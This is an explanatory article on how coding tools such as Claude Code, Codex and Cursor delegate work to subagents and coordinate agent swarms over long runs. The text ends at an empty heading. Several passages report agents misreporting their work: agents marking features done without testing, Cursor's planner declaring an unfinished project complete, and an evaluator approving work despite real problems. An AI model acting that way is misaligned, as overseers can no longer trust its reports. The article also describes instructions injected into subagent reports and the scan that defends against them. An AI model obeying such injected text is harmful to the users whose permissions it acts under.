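# Subagent swarms in coding tools: delegation, long runs and training for shared success

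## What subagents are and why coding tools use them

A subagent is an AI agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action such as editing a file or running a test, reading the result, and choosing again. Subagents are now common in coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and edit software for users. The user describes one job, and the agent that receives it may start three subagents or several hundred, give each a piece of the job, and combine their results. Agents delegate mostly because of how their loop handles text.

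### One agent, one task

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains Codex through a small job in which a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The model can only take in and produce text, so it cannot open the file itself. The software around it, called the harness, handles everything else. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search), a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory and, last, the user's request. The prompt then becomes a sequence of tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of a word.

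The model first outputs a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the README's text to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model may then make more requests to list folders, open a source file or write the diagram, and each result lengthens the prompt. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user instead of a tool request. In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram lacks the bike shed, and the loop restarts with a new prompt that begins with everything so far, including the command output.

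This growth is limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output combined. Windows have become very large. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 200,000 tokens, about the length of the Qur'an in English, and GPT 5.6 Sol at 1.05 million, well over the length of the King James Old Testament. Coding sessions can still outgrow them. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on one collection of real bug-fixing problems. That total presumably counts the same text many times, since the harness resends the history at every turn.

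The usual remedy is compaction. Once the conversation passes a set number of tokens, the harness replaces it with a much shorter version, and the agent continues from that. In early versions of Codex, the user had to type a command to start compaction, and the model wrote a summary of the conversation. By January 2026, Bolin writes, Codex compacted conversations automatically.

### Keeping clutter out of the conversation

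Suppose the README belongs to a system of forty services instead of one small program. To draw the diagram, the agent has to read dozens of files, most of which matter for only one box or arrow, and all that text stays in its conversation while it draws. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the Codex documentation on the feature, calls it "context pollution" when noisy intermediate output hides useful information, and "context rot" when performance declines as the conversation fills with less relevant detail. Delegation can avoid both problems, because a subagent starts with a fresh context window, reads the files of one service and returns only a paragraph. This keeps clutter out of the main conversation, whereas compaction removes it after it has built up.

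Studies differ considerably on how serious the harm is. Li and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism in which leftovers, such as a flawed early step or an abandoned candidate program, steer everything the model produces afterwards. In their account, a model that can solve a problem from a clean start often fails when given its own flawed reasoning. *CORVUS* (2026) cites earlier findings that models underuse information in the middle of long prompts, and that longer inputs can lower accuracy even when retrieval is perfect. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that agents in long coding conversations increasingly reread files and repeat failed tool calls.

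*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the steepest decline. Accuracy in three models fell from about 0.6 in the first five turns of a dialogue to about 0.1 after turn 20, even where the questions did not get harder. When a verified summary of the current state replaced the dialogue, GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.65 over turns 21 to 100. But GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a question-and-answer dialogue is quite different from software work.

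Newer models seem less prone to context rot. Belcak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of long tasks, first with the full history and then with compaction at thresholds of 36,000 tokens or fewer. Compaction changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points for Opus 4.5, and between −3.3 and +4.4 for GPT 5.6 Sol. If context rot were severe in these models, one would expect compaction to improve accuracy more. One likely reason for the small effect is that the conversations seldom became long. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, GPT 5.6 Sol's full-history runs peaked at a median of only 18,000 tokens. Compaction had a clearer effect on cost. Each token costs more to generate late in a long context, so frequent compaction cut the estimated cost of Opus 4.5's runs by a factor of between 2.2 and 8.8.

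*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) disputes the cause altogether. If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability r, a task of H dependent steps succeeds with probability of about r^H. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step would finish a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time, even with a tidy context. To separate the two explanations, Mittal gave nine models synthetic tasks with the same number of operations and either a complete or a shortened visible history. Success fell faster with the shortened history. The models were old (Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3), so the results are weak evidence about current tools. The argument still applies to delegation, because dividing a chain of dependent steps among several agents doesn't shorten the chain. Dividing it would help only if someone, or some test, checked the intermediate results.

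Working from summaries can also cause mistakes, and a subagent's report is a summary. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restored a simulated computer environment to its state at 590 points where compaction had occurred, then let the agent continue from the raw recent history and from the summary in separate runs. Agents that continued from the summary took more actions that failed or were blocked by the environment, starting with the first action, and repeated more earlier calls. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to delegation. Seven models had to fix chains of related bugs in one codebase, where each fix builds on the last. Compared with starting every bug from a correct codebase, accuracy dropped by 33% when the agent kept its raw history, 40% when it summarised, and 41% when it viewed and edited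 files through subagents. The editing subagent was typically a smaller model, and it carried out the main agent's edits rather than handling a self-contained piece of work. Still, the result suggests that a cleaner context is not always better. Delegation seems best suited to material from which the main agent needs only a conclusion.

### Working at the same time

The other reason to delegate is speed, which is a benefit even without context rot. A subagent reading the payment service does not have to wait for the one reading the login service. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives a similar example of an agent adding a new feature to a large codebase. The agent must find out how an existing service handles authentication, where the shared function for formatting dates is, and whether a suitable interface component already exists. Each question can be answered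 independently, so three subagents can work at once, and the wait is roughly as long as the slowest one takes.

*Kimi K2.5*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's announcement of its model of that name, reports that subagents cut running time by up to 4.5 times compared with a single agent. That figure is a best case from wide searches, which are unusually easy to divide. Subagents don't reduce the total amount of work. Each one makes its own model calls and runs its own tools, so OpenAI warns that such runs use more tokens than comparable runs by one agent. Steps also can't run in parallel if one needs the full output of the other. Anthropic's guidance *Building agents* (October 2026) keeps both reasons for using subagents and adds a further case, when an agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

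### Three ways to arrange a group

In the diagram job, the orchestrator is the agent that divides up the services, starts the other agents and draws the final picture. A swarm is many agents, often copies of one model, working at the same time toward a common goal, with or without an orchestrator. Product names do not follow these definitions closely, so asking how information travels between the agents is more useful than going by the name.

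In the simplest arrangement, subagents report to a parent. Claude Code's ordinary subagents work this way. Each returns its result to the main conversation, and Anthropic notes that they cannot talk to one another. If the subagent reading the login service finds something that the one reading the payment service needs, the parent has to pass it on.

Peers, by contrast, message each other directly. Claude Code offers this as a separate feature called "agent teams". Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documents a preview feature of its Antigravity coding tool in which named agents coordinate on a shared message board and a verifier checks their work. Information moves faster between peers, and mistakes presumably spread faster too.

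Independent runs have no common parent and no channel for messages. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* distinguishes subagents, which run inside one session, from separate sessions that a user starts in parallel and watches from one screen. Independent runs may still share an environment, such as a code repository, a test server or a database. One run can then change a file that another depends on, or leave behind a file that another uses, whether or not anybody intended it.

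Real systems mix these arrangements. *79 Claude Code subagents shared one git checkout with no worktrees* (rulestack, 2026) describes a single Claude Code session that ran 79 subagents in about two hours on 10 November 2026. The subagents had one parent, but they also shared one working copy of the repository, so locks had to queue the writes that could collide.

### From a handful to a thousand

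Subagents are a recent feature of coding tools. Claude Code had them by August 2025, when Anthropic documented them as specialised assistants with their own instructions, tools and context windows. In early 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 with a trial feature, Agent Swarm, in which the model directs up to 100 subagents across as many as 1,500 tool calls. Willison (2026) reports in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* that Codex subagents became generally available on 16 March 2026 after several weeks of preview. Willison found them very similar to Claude Code's and listed equivalents in Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Visual Studio Code and Cursor.

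By the autumn the upper limits had risen about tenfold. In October Anthropic began letting a main agent in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents, distribute work among up to 1,000 subagents, according to Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026), a machine-written digest of a report in The Decoder. A month later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers worked for 28.7 hours and produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They started with 47 lemmas from an earlier proof, which dozens of agents and a researcher had needed 11 days to write. The 79 agents that rulestack counted are probably a better guide to what an ambitious user does, since the thousand-agent run was an experiment by the model's own developer.

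### Prompted groups and trained groups

A group of agents can learn to organise itself through training, usually reinforcement learning, or it can be given instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times. Each attempt produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of actions the model took and the results it received. A scoring rule then turns the outcome into a number called the reward. For a coding task, the reward might be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. People only have to specify how to score the result, not which actions to take, so training reinforces whatever led to a high score, whether or not they intended it. Training also depends on the information the model had during each attempt. *T1* (2026), on training agents that work in a command-line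 terminal, describes a run in which a configuration error made 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary fail during compaction. The agents forgot finished work and repeated it, and the average attempt at a task grew from 22 turns to 30, but the run kept producing trajectories and rewards as normal.

The thousand-agent proof shows how far instructions alone can organise a group. The prompt told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and check with it if a task was unclear. According to Martin, the team was given no other structure. Rewriting a few sentences of the prompt would have organised the same model differently. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI instead used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator to divide tasks, while leaving the subagents' parameters unchanged. The habit of splitting work is therefore part of the model,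 whether or not the prompt mentions it. The two approaches can also overlap, since a prompt may assemble models that were already trained to work with others. In that case, the prompt only partly explains how the group behaves.

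## How an agent delegates work in Claude Code and Codex

An agent delegates work by calling a tool, just as it does to read a file. In Claude Code, the tool is named Agent, and the call includes a written assignment. The harness starts the subagent and later adds its final message to the parent's conversation. The parent usually sees nothing else of the subagent's work. Most of what the two agents know about each other's work therefore comes from two short texts, the assignment and the final message, and either can leave out something important.

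### The decision to delegate

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a small example of delegation. Claude, the model in Claude Code, has just fixed a bug in how a program renews login credentials and added a test. The simulated user then types, "Use a subagent to research session timeout handling, then fix it." The subagent only has to find out how the program ends inactive sessions, and the parent agent will change the code.

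Claude Code can also delegate without such a request. Anthropic writes that, as of 29 November 2026, the model decides based on the user's task, the current context and a short description of each type of subagent. Three built-in types cover most work. Explore searches a codebase but has no tools for editing files, Plan gathers information for a plan, and general-purpose can both investigate and edit. Users can add their own types by writing a text file. The file for Anthropic's example, code-improver, contains a name, a description, three tools for reading and searching, a choice of model and two sentences of instructions.

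Putting "use proactively" in a subagent's description encourages the model to delegate more often. The parent agent's context includes all the descriptions, and Claude Code shows a warning once they exceed 15,000 tokens in total. A user can select a particular subagent by typing @ and its name. If the user names it in an ordinary sentence instead, the model decides whether to use it.

A new subagent may spend its first few turns finding out what the parent already knows. Anthropic therefore recommends staying in the main conversation for quick edits, tasks with a lot of back-and-forth, and projects whose planning, coding and testing need the same background.

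### The assignment

The subagent in the timeout example works from a task message that Claude writes. The parent already has the login code, the test results and the user's earlier remarks in its context, but none of that reaches the subagent unless the message includes it. "Research session timeout handling" would be enough to start a search, but a better message would also name the files the parent has already found and explain that a fix will follow. OpenAI similarly advises Codex users to explain how to divide the work, whether to wait for every agent, and what each should return.

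A Claude Code subagent normally starts with the instructions for its type, details such as the working directory, a snapshot of the repository's state, and the CLAUDE.md files, in which users keep standing instructions for the model. It does not get the files the parent has read or the parent's saved memory. Explore and Plan also start without the snapshot and the CLAUDE.md files, which makes them faster and cheaper but can cause them to miss a rule. Anthropic gives the example of a rule to ignore the vendor/ directory, where projects often keep other people's code. Unless the assignment repeats that rule, Explore may search the directory and report on code that nobody on the project maintains.

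Claude Code can avoid this problem with a fork, a subagent that inherits the parent's entire conversation, instructions, tools and model, so the parent doesn't have to restate anything. A fork's first request is also relatively cheap, because the service has already processed and cached the same text. But the fork also inherits all the clutter that delegation should avoid, and the parent still receives only its final result. Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code has by default let the model start forks on its own.

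### Tools, models and permissions

Subagents inherit most of the parent's tools, including connections to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Claude Code withholds a few tools. For instance, an ordinary subagent can't ask the user questions, so it may have to guess what an unclear assignment means.

A user-defined subagent runs on the parent's model by default. Its definition can name a cheaper model, but the subagent then also gets that model's context window, which may be smaller. Before version 2.1.198, the Explore subagent always ran on Haiku, a small model. It now generally uses the parent's model, except that on Anthropic's own service it uses Opus when the parent runs on the more expensive Fable.

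A Claude Code subagent inherits the main conversation's permission mode, which determines which actions need the user's approval. If that mode skips approval prompts, accepts file edits automatically or lets a classifier judge each action, Claude Code ignores any stricter mode in the subagent's definition. If the main conversation asks for approval as usual, the definition can change the subagent's mode but can't turn off approval altogether.

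Codex subagents inherit the session's sandbox, which limits the files and network connections their commands can reach. According to OpenAI's documentation of 3 September 2026, choices the user makes during a session, such as the full-access flag --yolo, override the defaults in a custom agent's file. A reviewer configured as read-only could therefore edit files if the user gave the whole session full access. In both tools, it is safer to set the session's permissions with its least trusted subagent in mind.

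Removing tools is a more dependable restriction, provided that no remaining tool can do the same thing. Anthropic's example code reviewer lacks the Edit and Write tools but keeps the shell, so it can still change files. For a subagent that should only read from a database, Anthropic uses a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before each command. Anthropic instructs the subagent to refuse requests to change data, and the script blocks any such command that the subagent issues anyway.

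### The run

A subagent runs the usual loop of requests and results, and compacts its own conversation when its context window fills. Claude Code runs it in the background by default, so the user can keep working. If the subagent needs approval, the prompt appears in the main session with the subagent's name on it. Permission granted for the rest of the session also covers the main conversation, which the user may not expect. In Codex, an action that needs new approval fails if there is no way to request it during the run, as in an automated job, and the error goes back to the parent.

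Subagents can also delegate, and Claude Code by default allows three layers of them below the main conversation. Anthropic suggests nesting for a reviewer that starts one verifier for each problem it finds. In a terminal session, the reviewer waits for its verifiers and then returns a single report, so the main agent never reads what the verifiers wrote. A detail found in the third layer reaches the main conversation only if three successive summaries include it.

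### What the report leaves out

In Anthropic's simulation, the subagent reads about 6,100 tokens of material and returns a report of about 420. Anthropic calls these figures representative, so they illustrate the mechanism rather than measure a typical saving. The report keeps about 5,680 tokens out of the parent agent's context, less than 3% of the simulated 200,000-token window. The saving grows with each turn because the harness resends the whole conversation. Over thirty more turns, the parent avoids about 170,000 tokens of repeated input, although caching makes repeated input cheaper.

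Long reports from subagents can use up the space that delegation saves in the parent's context window. Twenty reports of 420 tokens add 8,400 tokens, while twenty of 5,000 tokens would fill half the window.

Most of the 93% that the parent never sees is presumably irrelevant, but it can include an important detail that the subagent had no reason to report. Suppose the subagent reports that the server should end a session after 30 minutes without activity, and that the check for this, in a file it names, skips some requests. One of the files it read also had a comment saying that the mobile app contacts the server only every 45 minutes. The subagent leaves this out because it was asked how timeouts work, not what depends on them. The parent fixes the check, every test passes, and the server starts logging out mobile users. An agent that had read the files itself might have made the same mistake,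 but it would at least have had the comment in its context, whereas the parent can't tell from the report that anything is missing.

Uncertainty can disappear in the same way. A subagent that finds two conflicting settings and guesses which one takes effect may report only the guess. The parent can reduce both risks by asking for file references, as OpenAI's sample review prompt does, and by opening the relevant lines before it edits anything. The parent then rereads only a few hundred tokens instead of reading all 6,100.

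A report may also contain instructions aimed at the main agent, which the subagent picked up from files, web pages or command output. Claude Code therefore scans every report before the parent reads it. It inserts a backslash into text that imitates its own messages, and adds a warning line if the report mentions settings that bypass permissions. A header also marks the report as coming from a subagent, whose words don't carry the user's authority. The scan doesn't remove any text or check whether it is malicious, so a harmful suggestion in ordinary prose could pass through unmarked. Any action the parent then takes still goes through the usual permission checks.

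### Following up, stopping and resuming

If a subagent's report lacks detail, the parent in Claude Code can send a message to the subagent's ID, and the subagent resumes with its full history, including everything it read. In the timeout example, the parent could ask what else depends on the 30-minute limit, and the comment about the mobile app would still be in the subagent's context unless compaction had removed it. Resuming a subagent is less dependable with Explore and Plan, which can finish without supplying an ID. Anthropic recommends other subagent types for work that will continue later.

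Claude Code keeps each subagent's transcript for 30 days by default and stores it separately from the main conversation, so compacting that conversation doesn't affect it. If a subagent reaches a set limit on turns, Claude Code marks its output as partial, and Claude can resume the subagent. If the user stops a subagent by hand, Claude Code rejects Claude's messages to it until the user resumes it.

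Codex also keeps its subagents available. Shi's *Codex source dive subagents*, a reading of the program's source code, describes each one as a named, recoverable thread in a tree. In Shi's example, the root agent works on the main patch while three threads compare data formats, add tests and run a benchmark. The root can continue working, then wait for a thread, message it or interrupt it as results appear. Users can open a thread with the /agent command, or ask Codex to redirect, stop or close it.

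### Who starts a delegation, and how far it can spread

| | Claude Code, 29 November 2026 | Codex, 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a delegation | The model, with or without a request | The user, or instructions in the project or a skill |
| Built-in types | Explore, Plan, general-purpose | explorer, worker, default |
| Custom types | Markdown file | TOML configuration file |
| Running at once | 20 by default | Adjustable; Codex chooses the default |
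| Nesting | Three layers by default | No nesting setting |
| Collecting results | Each report arrives when its subagent finishes | Codex waits for all requested results, then combines them |

Codex's rule on who starts a delegation changed several times in 2026, so guides to it disagree. In mid-June, OpenAI wrote that Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a version released on 22 June added three modes: no delegation, delegation on request, and proactive delegation. By September, OpenAI's rule was that Codex on a user's own machine delegates when the user directly asks, or when a skill (a packaged set of instructions) or AGENTS.md calls for it. AGENTS.md is a project file of standing instructions, much like CLAUDE.md, so one line in it can cause delegation in every session on the project.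 ChatGPT Work, a related product that runs on OpenAI's servers, let the model delegate on its own initiative at the Ultra setting.

Codex's current limit on nesting is less clear. In June, Codex allowed one layer of subagents by default, and OpenAI advised against raising the limit. It warned that with deeper nesting, a broad instruction to delegate could make each new agent start more agents, increasing the cost. The September settings cap simultaneous threads but do not limit depth, so the old default may no longer apply. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file from the same month, sets the cap at six threads. It also includes a token budget for a whole run, which would limit the cost directly, but that feature was still under development and off by default.

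Claude Code allows up to 20 subagents to run at the same time, but a session can start any number in total. The limit of 20 doesn't apply in ultracode mode, and agent teams and scripted workflows have their own limits.

### Agent teams and scripted workflows

Claude Code's agent teams let agents share information without passing it through a parent. One session acts as the lead and starts others as teammates. Each teammate is a full Claude Code session, and the whole team shares a task list. The feature is off by default, and Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* labels it experimental.

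*Agent Teams*, an unofficial summary from May 2026, describes how the task list works. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and may depend on other tasks. A free teammate can claim the next available task, and a file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same one. When a task is completed, any tasks that were waiting only for it become available. Teammates don't receive the lead's conversation, so the wording of their assignments still matters. In *Claude Code Swarms*, Osmani warns that "Build me an app" wastes tokens, whereas a specification of five clearly defined endpoints (the addresses at which a program accepts requests) produces good results.

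According to a community guide from June 2026, also titled *Agent Teams*, a session could have only one team, and teammates could not start teams of their own. Turning the feature on also affects ordinary delegation, because a named subagent in an interactive session generally starts as a teammate, and Claude may name a new subagent without asking the user. The named subagent then works in the main session's directory, even if its definition asks for a separate worktree.

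Dynamic workflows use a script to coordinate subagents. According to Anthropic, Claude writes or runs the script, which starts many subagents and checks their findings against each other. For a security review, the script might start one subagent per service, collect the reported flaws, and start a new subagent to try to disprove each one. A loop in the script goes through the whole list, whereas an orchestrator with a long conversation might skip a service or a check. Scripts are less suited to jobs where early results should change the plan. The /workflows command shows a run's current phase and how many agents have finished.

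In June 2026 Codex had a similar experimental feature. It started one worker for each row of a CSV file (a plain-text table) and gave every worker the same instruction with that row's values filled in. The user could require each worker to return the same fields, such as a risk and a suggested follow-up. Each worker had to report exactly once, and Codex marked a missing report as an error in the exported results. Required fields make a report less likely to omit information that someone thought to request in advance.

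### Delegation on OpenAI's servers

When Codex runs on a user's machine, it starts subagent threads there, and each thread makes its own calls to OpenAI's models. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026) contrasts this with a newer option for developers who build their own applications using the Responses API, OpenAI's interface for sending requests to its models. When the API's multi-agent feature is on, a request goes to a root agent, and OpenAI's servers run any subagents that agent starts.

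OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide of July 2026 lists six actions agents can take: start a subagent, send a message, assign a further task, wait for an update, interrupt another agent, and list all agents with their status. An agent that starts a subagent also decides how much of its own conversation to pass on, so it can choose something between a fresh subagent and a fork. By default, up to three subagents can run at once, with no fixed limit on nesting or on the total number. All of them use the same model and tools. OpenAI adds instructions that the developer can't remove, including that all agents in the team are "equally intelligent and capable". The developer can add others, such as to delegate only when the user asks.

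A subagent may need a function that only the developer's application can run, such as a lookup in a company database. Over HTTP, the application can't send back any results until every active agent has either finished or paused to wait for a function result, so one slow subagent can hold up the others. A WebSocket connection stays open, which lets the application return each result as soon as it is ready.

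The application can identify the sender and recipient of each message between agents, but OpenAI encrypts the text. If a subagent returns poor work, the developer can't read its assignment to check whether the instructions caused the problem. The multi-agent feature was still in beta when OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026.

OpenAI opened a second service, the Agents API, as a public beta on 10 September 2026. *Introducing the Agents API* describes it as a managed version of the Codex harness, so developers don't have to build the agent loop themselves. OpenAI's delegation guide for the service, *Multi-agent* (October 2026), gives a default of six simultaneous subagents. They share the main agent's files and must coordinate if they edit the same ones. They also inherit the main agent's MCP tools and the credentials for them, so a subagent that only has to summarise a document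 may have the same access to a company's systems as the main agent.

Developers can inspect more of the work in this version. The live stream omits some messages between agents, but the application can retrieve each subagent's saved history and identify which agent ran a given command. If a subagent reports that the tests passed, the developer can check whether it ran them.

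## How a group of agents keeps a project going for hours or days

A parent agent that delegates for an hour can keep the whole plan in its own conversation, but a project that runs for days outlasts any one conversation because context windows fill up, programs crash and agents stop before the work is done. The goal, plan, division of work, past decisions and code must therefore be stored outside the agents, where a new agent can find them. If a new agent finds the code but no plan, it may conclude that the project is finished. Even with the plan, it may unknowingly undo an earlier decision if it can't find a record of it.

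### Notes for the next agent

Anthropic worked on this problem in 2025 with a single agent that continued one project across many sessions. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary by ericfode, lists the typical failures. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code with no explanation. Later agents saw how much was already built and declared the project complete. Agents also marked features as done without testing them end to end.

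Anthropic addressed this by having a first agent write the missing information into files. According to AI Engineer's notes on a conference talk, this agent turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a feature list, a progress file, a code repository, a start-up script and flags that record which features pass their tests. Each later session takes one feature from the list, builds it and updates the files for the next session.

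In what Anthropic calls a context reset, the harness clears the context window and starts a fresh agent from such files, instead of compacting the old agent's conversation. In its 2026 account of building whole applications with agents, Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed resets because, even after compaction, it hurried to finish as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and Anthropic writes in *Scaling Managed Agents* that the resets had become "dead weight". The newer harness ran each agent as one continuous session. Handovers still happen in a swarm, whichever model it uses, because most agents join a project that others have already started.

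An agent that takes over a project can learn surprisingly little from the code alone. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at set points in 75 real bug-fixing tasks, which produced 181 half-finished repositories. A second agent then took over each repository four times: with only the files, with the first agent's full log, with a free-form summary, and with structured notes on what had changed, what the tests had shown and what was still uncertain. Compared with the files alone, the log or notes cut the median number of steps by 20–59% and the number of prompt tokens by 42–63%. The share of tasks solved improved less. It rose by 6 to 15 percentage points with the full log, but with notes the gain was statistically significant for only one of the three successor models.

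Agents that took over with only the files needed the most steps when the first agent had already seen a test fail and tried a fix, because the files don't show which attempts failed. The full log does, but including it made the median opening prompt 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 for structured notes. The tasks would take a human at most four hours, and the agents ran on fairly small open models. After hundreds of agents had worked for a week, no successor could read the full log, so it would have to rely on notes.

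A log is still useful as a backup. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic stores every event of a session in a log outside both the context window and the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. An agent can also use the log to look up details that compaction removed from its context. Shi reports that Codex also saves the links between its subagent threads, so it can restore the whole group after a restart.

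### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a group of agents that coordinated through little more than progress files. In early 2026, Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Each copy worked in its own isolated environment. Whenever a session ended, a short script started another with no memory of the last. There was no orchestrator, and the agents could not message each other. New agents read the progress files to learn where the project stood, and an agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of the approaches that had failed.

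The agents shared code through Git, a version control system that stores a project's history and combines changes, and they divided the work with lock files. To claim a task, an agent added a text file such as parse_if_statement.txt to a folder in the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second agent to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and deleted its lock file.

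The agents worked from tests instead of a plan, and Carlini spent most of the effort on those tests. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could choose a different one to fix. The test program printed only a few lines, to keep clutter out of the agents' context, and wrote the rest to a file. It also had a fast mode that ran a 1% or 10% sample of the tests. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could tell whether it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents, so the group still covered everything.

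This arrangement stopped working when the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, because that is one huge job instead of hundreds of small ones. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new one. If the kernel then failed, the problem was in the files the new compiler had built, and an agent could narrow it down by moving more of them to GCC. This gave each agent different files and different bugs to work on.

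After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler. It can build Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still uses GCC for one part of the start-up code on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisation switched off. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, creator of the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic checks on new commits (saved changes), but fixes for the remaining faults still often broke something else.

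### Checking work that has no ready-made tests

Few projects have an established program like GCC to compare against, so Anthropic's application harness used another agent to test the work. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator built one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would. Before any coding, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. For one stage of a game-making program, this agreement had 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

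A single agent's version of the same program, built from the same request, looked plausible, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced a playable version but cost more than 20 times as much. The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning because in early runs it found real problems, then found reasons to approve the work anyway. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the feature-by-feature stages and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. By then, the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks that the model handled reliably alone, but it still caught that some of a music program's features existed only as buttons.

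### Why separate copies are not enough

Carlini gave every agent its own full copy of the repository. Worktrees also keep agents' work separate, but with less overhead, because each is a working folder attached to one shared repository. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls worktrees the safest default for simultaneous changes. Claude Code blocks a worktree session from editing the main folder and from running many shell commands that might reach it. Worktrees still share some things, including the repository's history, the project's plugins and, on most systems, any permission the user has granted with "don't ask again". The handbook recommends running tests in each worktree before merging and again afterwards.

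Testing again after the merge is necessary because, as *Claim Plane* (2026) points out, separating files does not make two planned changes compatible. Suppose one agent changes a function to return a time limit in seconds instead of minutes, while another writes new code that expects minutes. Because the edits are in different files, Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and users are logged out sixty times too late. The number of possible clashes also grows quickly. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that k open changes form k(k−1)/2 pairs, which is 120 pairs for 16 changes and 44,850 for 300. In its sample of 715 pairs, 47.3% of the conflicts that Git did detect were between changes with no edited files in common, presumably because the branches also carried other changes. Assigning each agent its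 own files would not have prevented these conflicts.

Locks prevent two agents from doing the same task. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) built and tested a tool that records agents' claims on tasks in a permanent log inside Git. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%, and useful output more than tripled. A simpler tracker that kept the claims in a file lost some of them when agents wrote to it at the same time.

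Cursor, which makes a coding tool of the same name, tried without success to coordinate agents of equal rank through a shared file. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the company's first account of its swarm, describes how the agents recorded their tasks in the file and had to lock it before writing. They held the lock too long, forgot to release it or wrote without it, and 20 agents produced about as much as two or three. Cursor then replaced the lock with a check that rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked better, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts. Carlini's agents probably managed without a leader because each task had its own lock and the failing tests showed them what to do next.

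### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor's next designs gave agents different ranks. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin traces the changes through a project to build a web browser from scratch, which ran until early 2026. In the first version, a planner wrote the whole plan, an executor handed out tasks and a judge decided whether to run another round. No round could end until its slowest worker finished. Cursor then dropped the rounds and merged the planner and executor into one agent, which had too much to do. It stopped launching workers, did the coding itself and declared the project finished when it was not.

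The final design is a tree. A root planner is responsible for the user's whole request and writes no code. When part of the job is large enough, the root planner starts a subplanner, which is fully responsible for that part and can start its own subplanners. Workers each take one task, complete it in their own copy of the repository and send a single report to the planner that requested the task. The report covers the work done, any departures from the task and any concerns. It reaches the planner as a new message, so a planner that had treated its part as finished may start planning again. Workers have no information about each other or the wider project.

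Lin later argued that this division of memory explains the swarm's success better than the number of agents working at once. Planning and coding happen in separate contexts, so neither context fills up with material from the other. Planners also regularly rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, so old plans don't pile up.

Two attempts at strict quality control slowed Cursor's swarm. An integrator agent that checked all work before merging became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers, so Cursor removed it. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, one typo could halt the project while many agents rushed to fix it and overwrote each other's changes. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and suggests a clean-up before release.

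The browser swarm ran for about a week, peaked at around 1,000 commits an hour and wrote over a million lines of code. According to R&D World, the browser had many bugs but could load google.com. Fortune (2026) judged such systems too buggy, incomplete and expensive for business use. Cursor itself never intended the browser for outside users.

### A thousand commits a second

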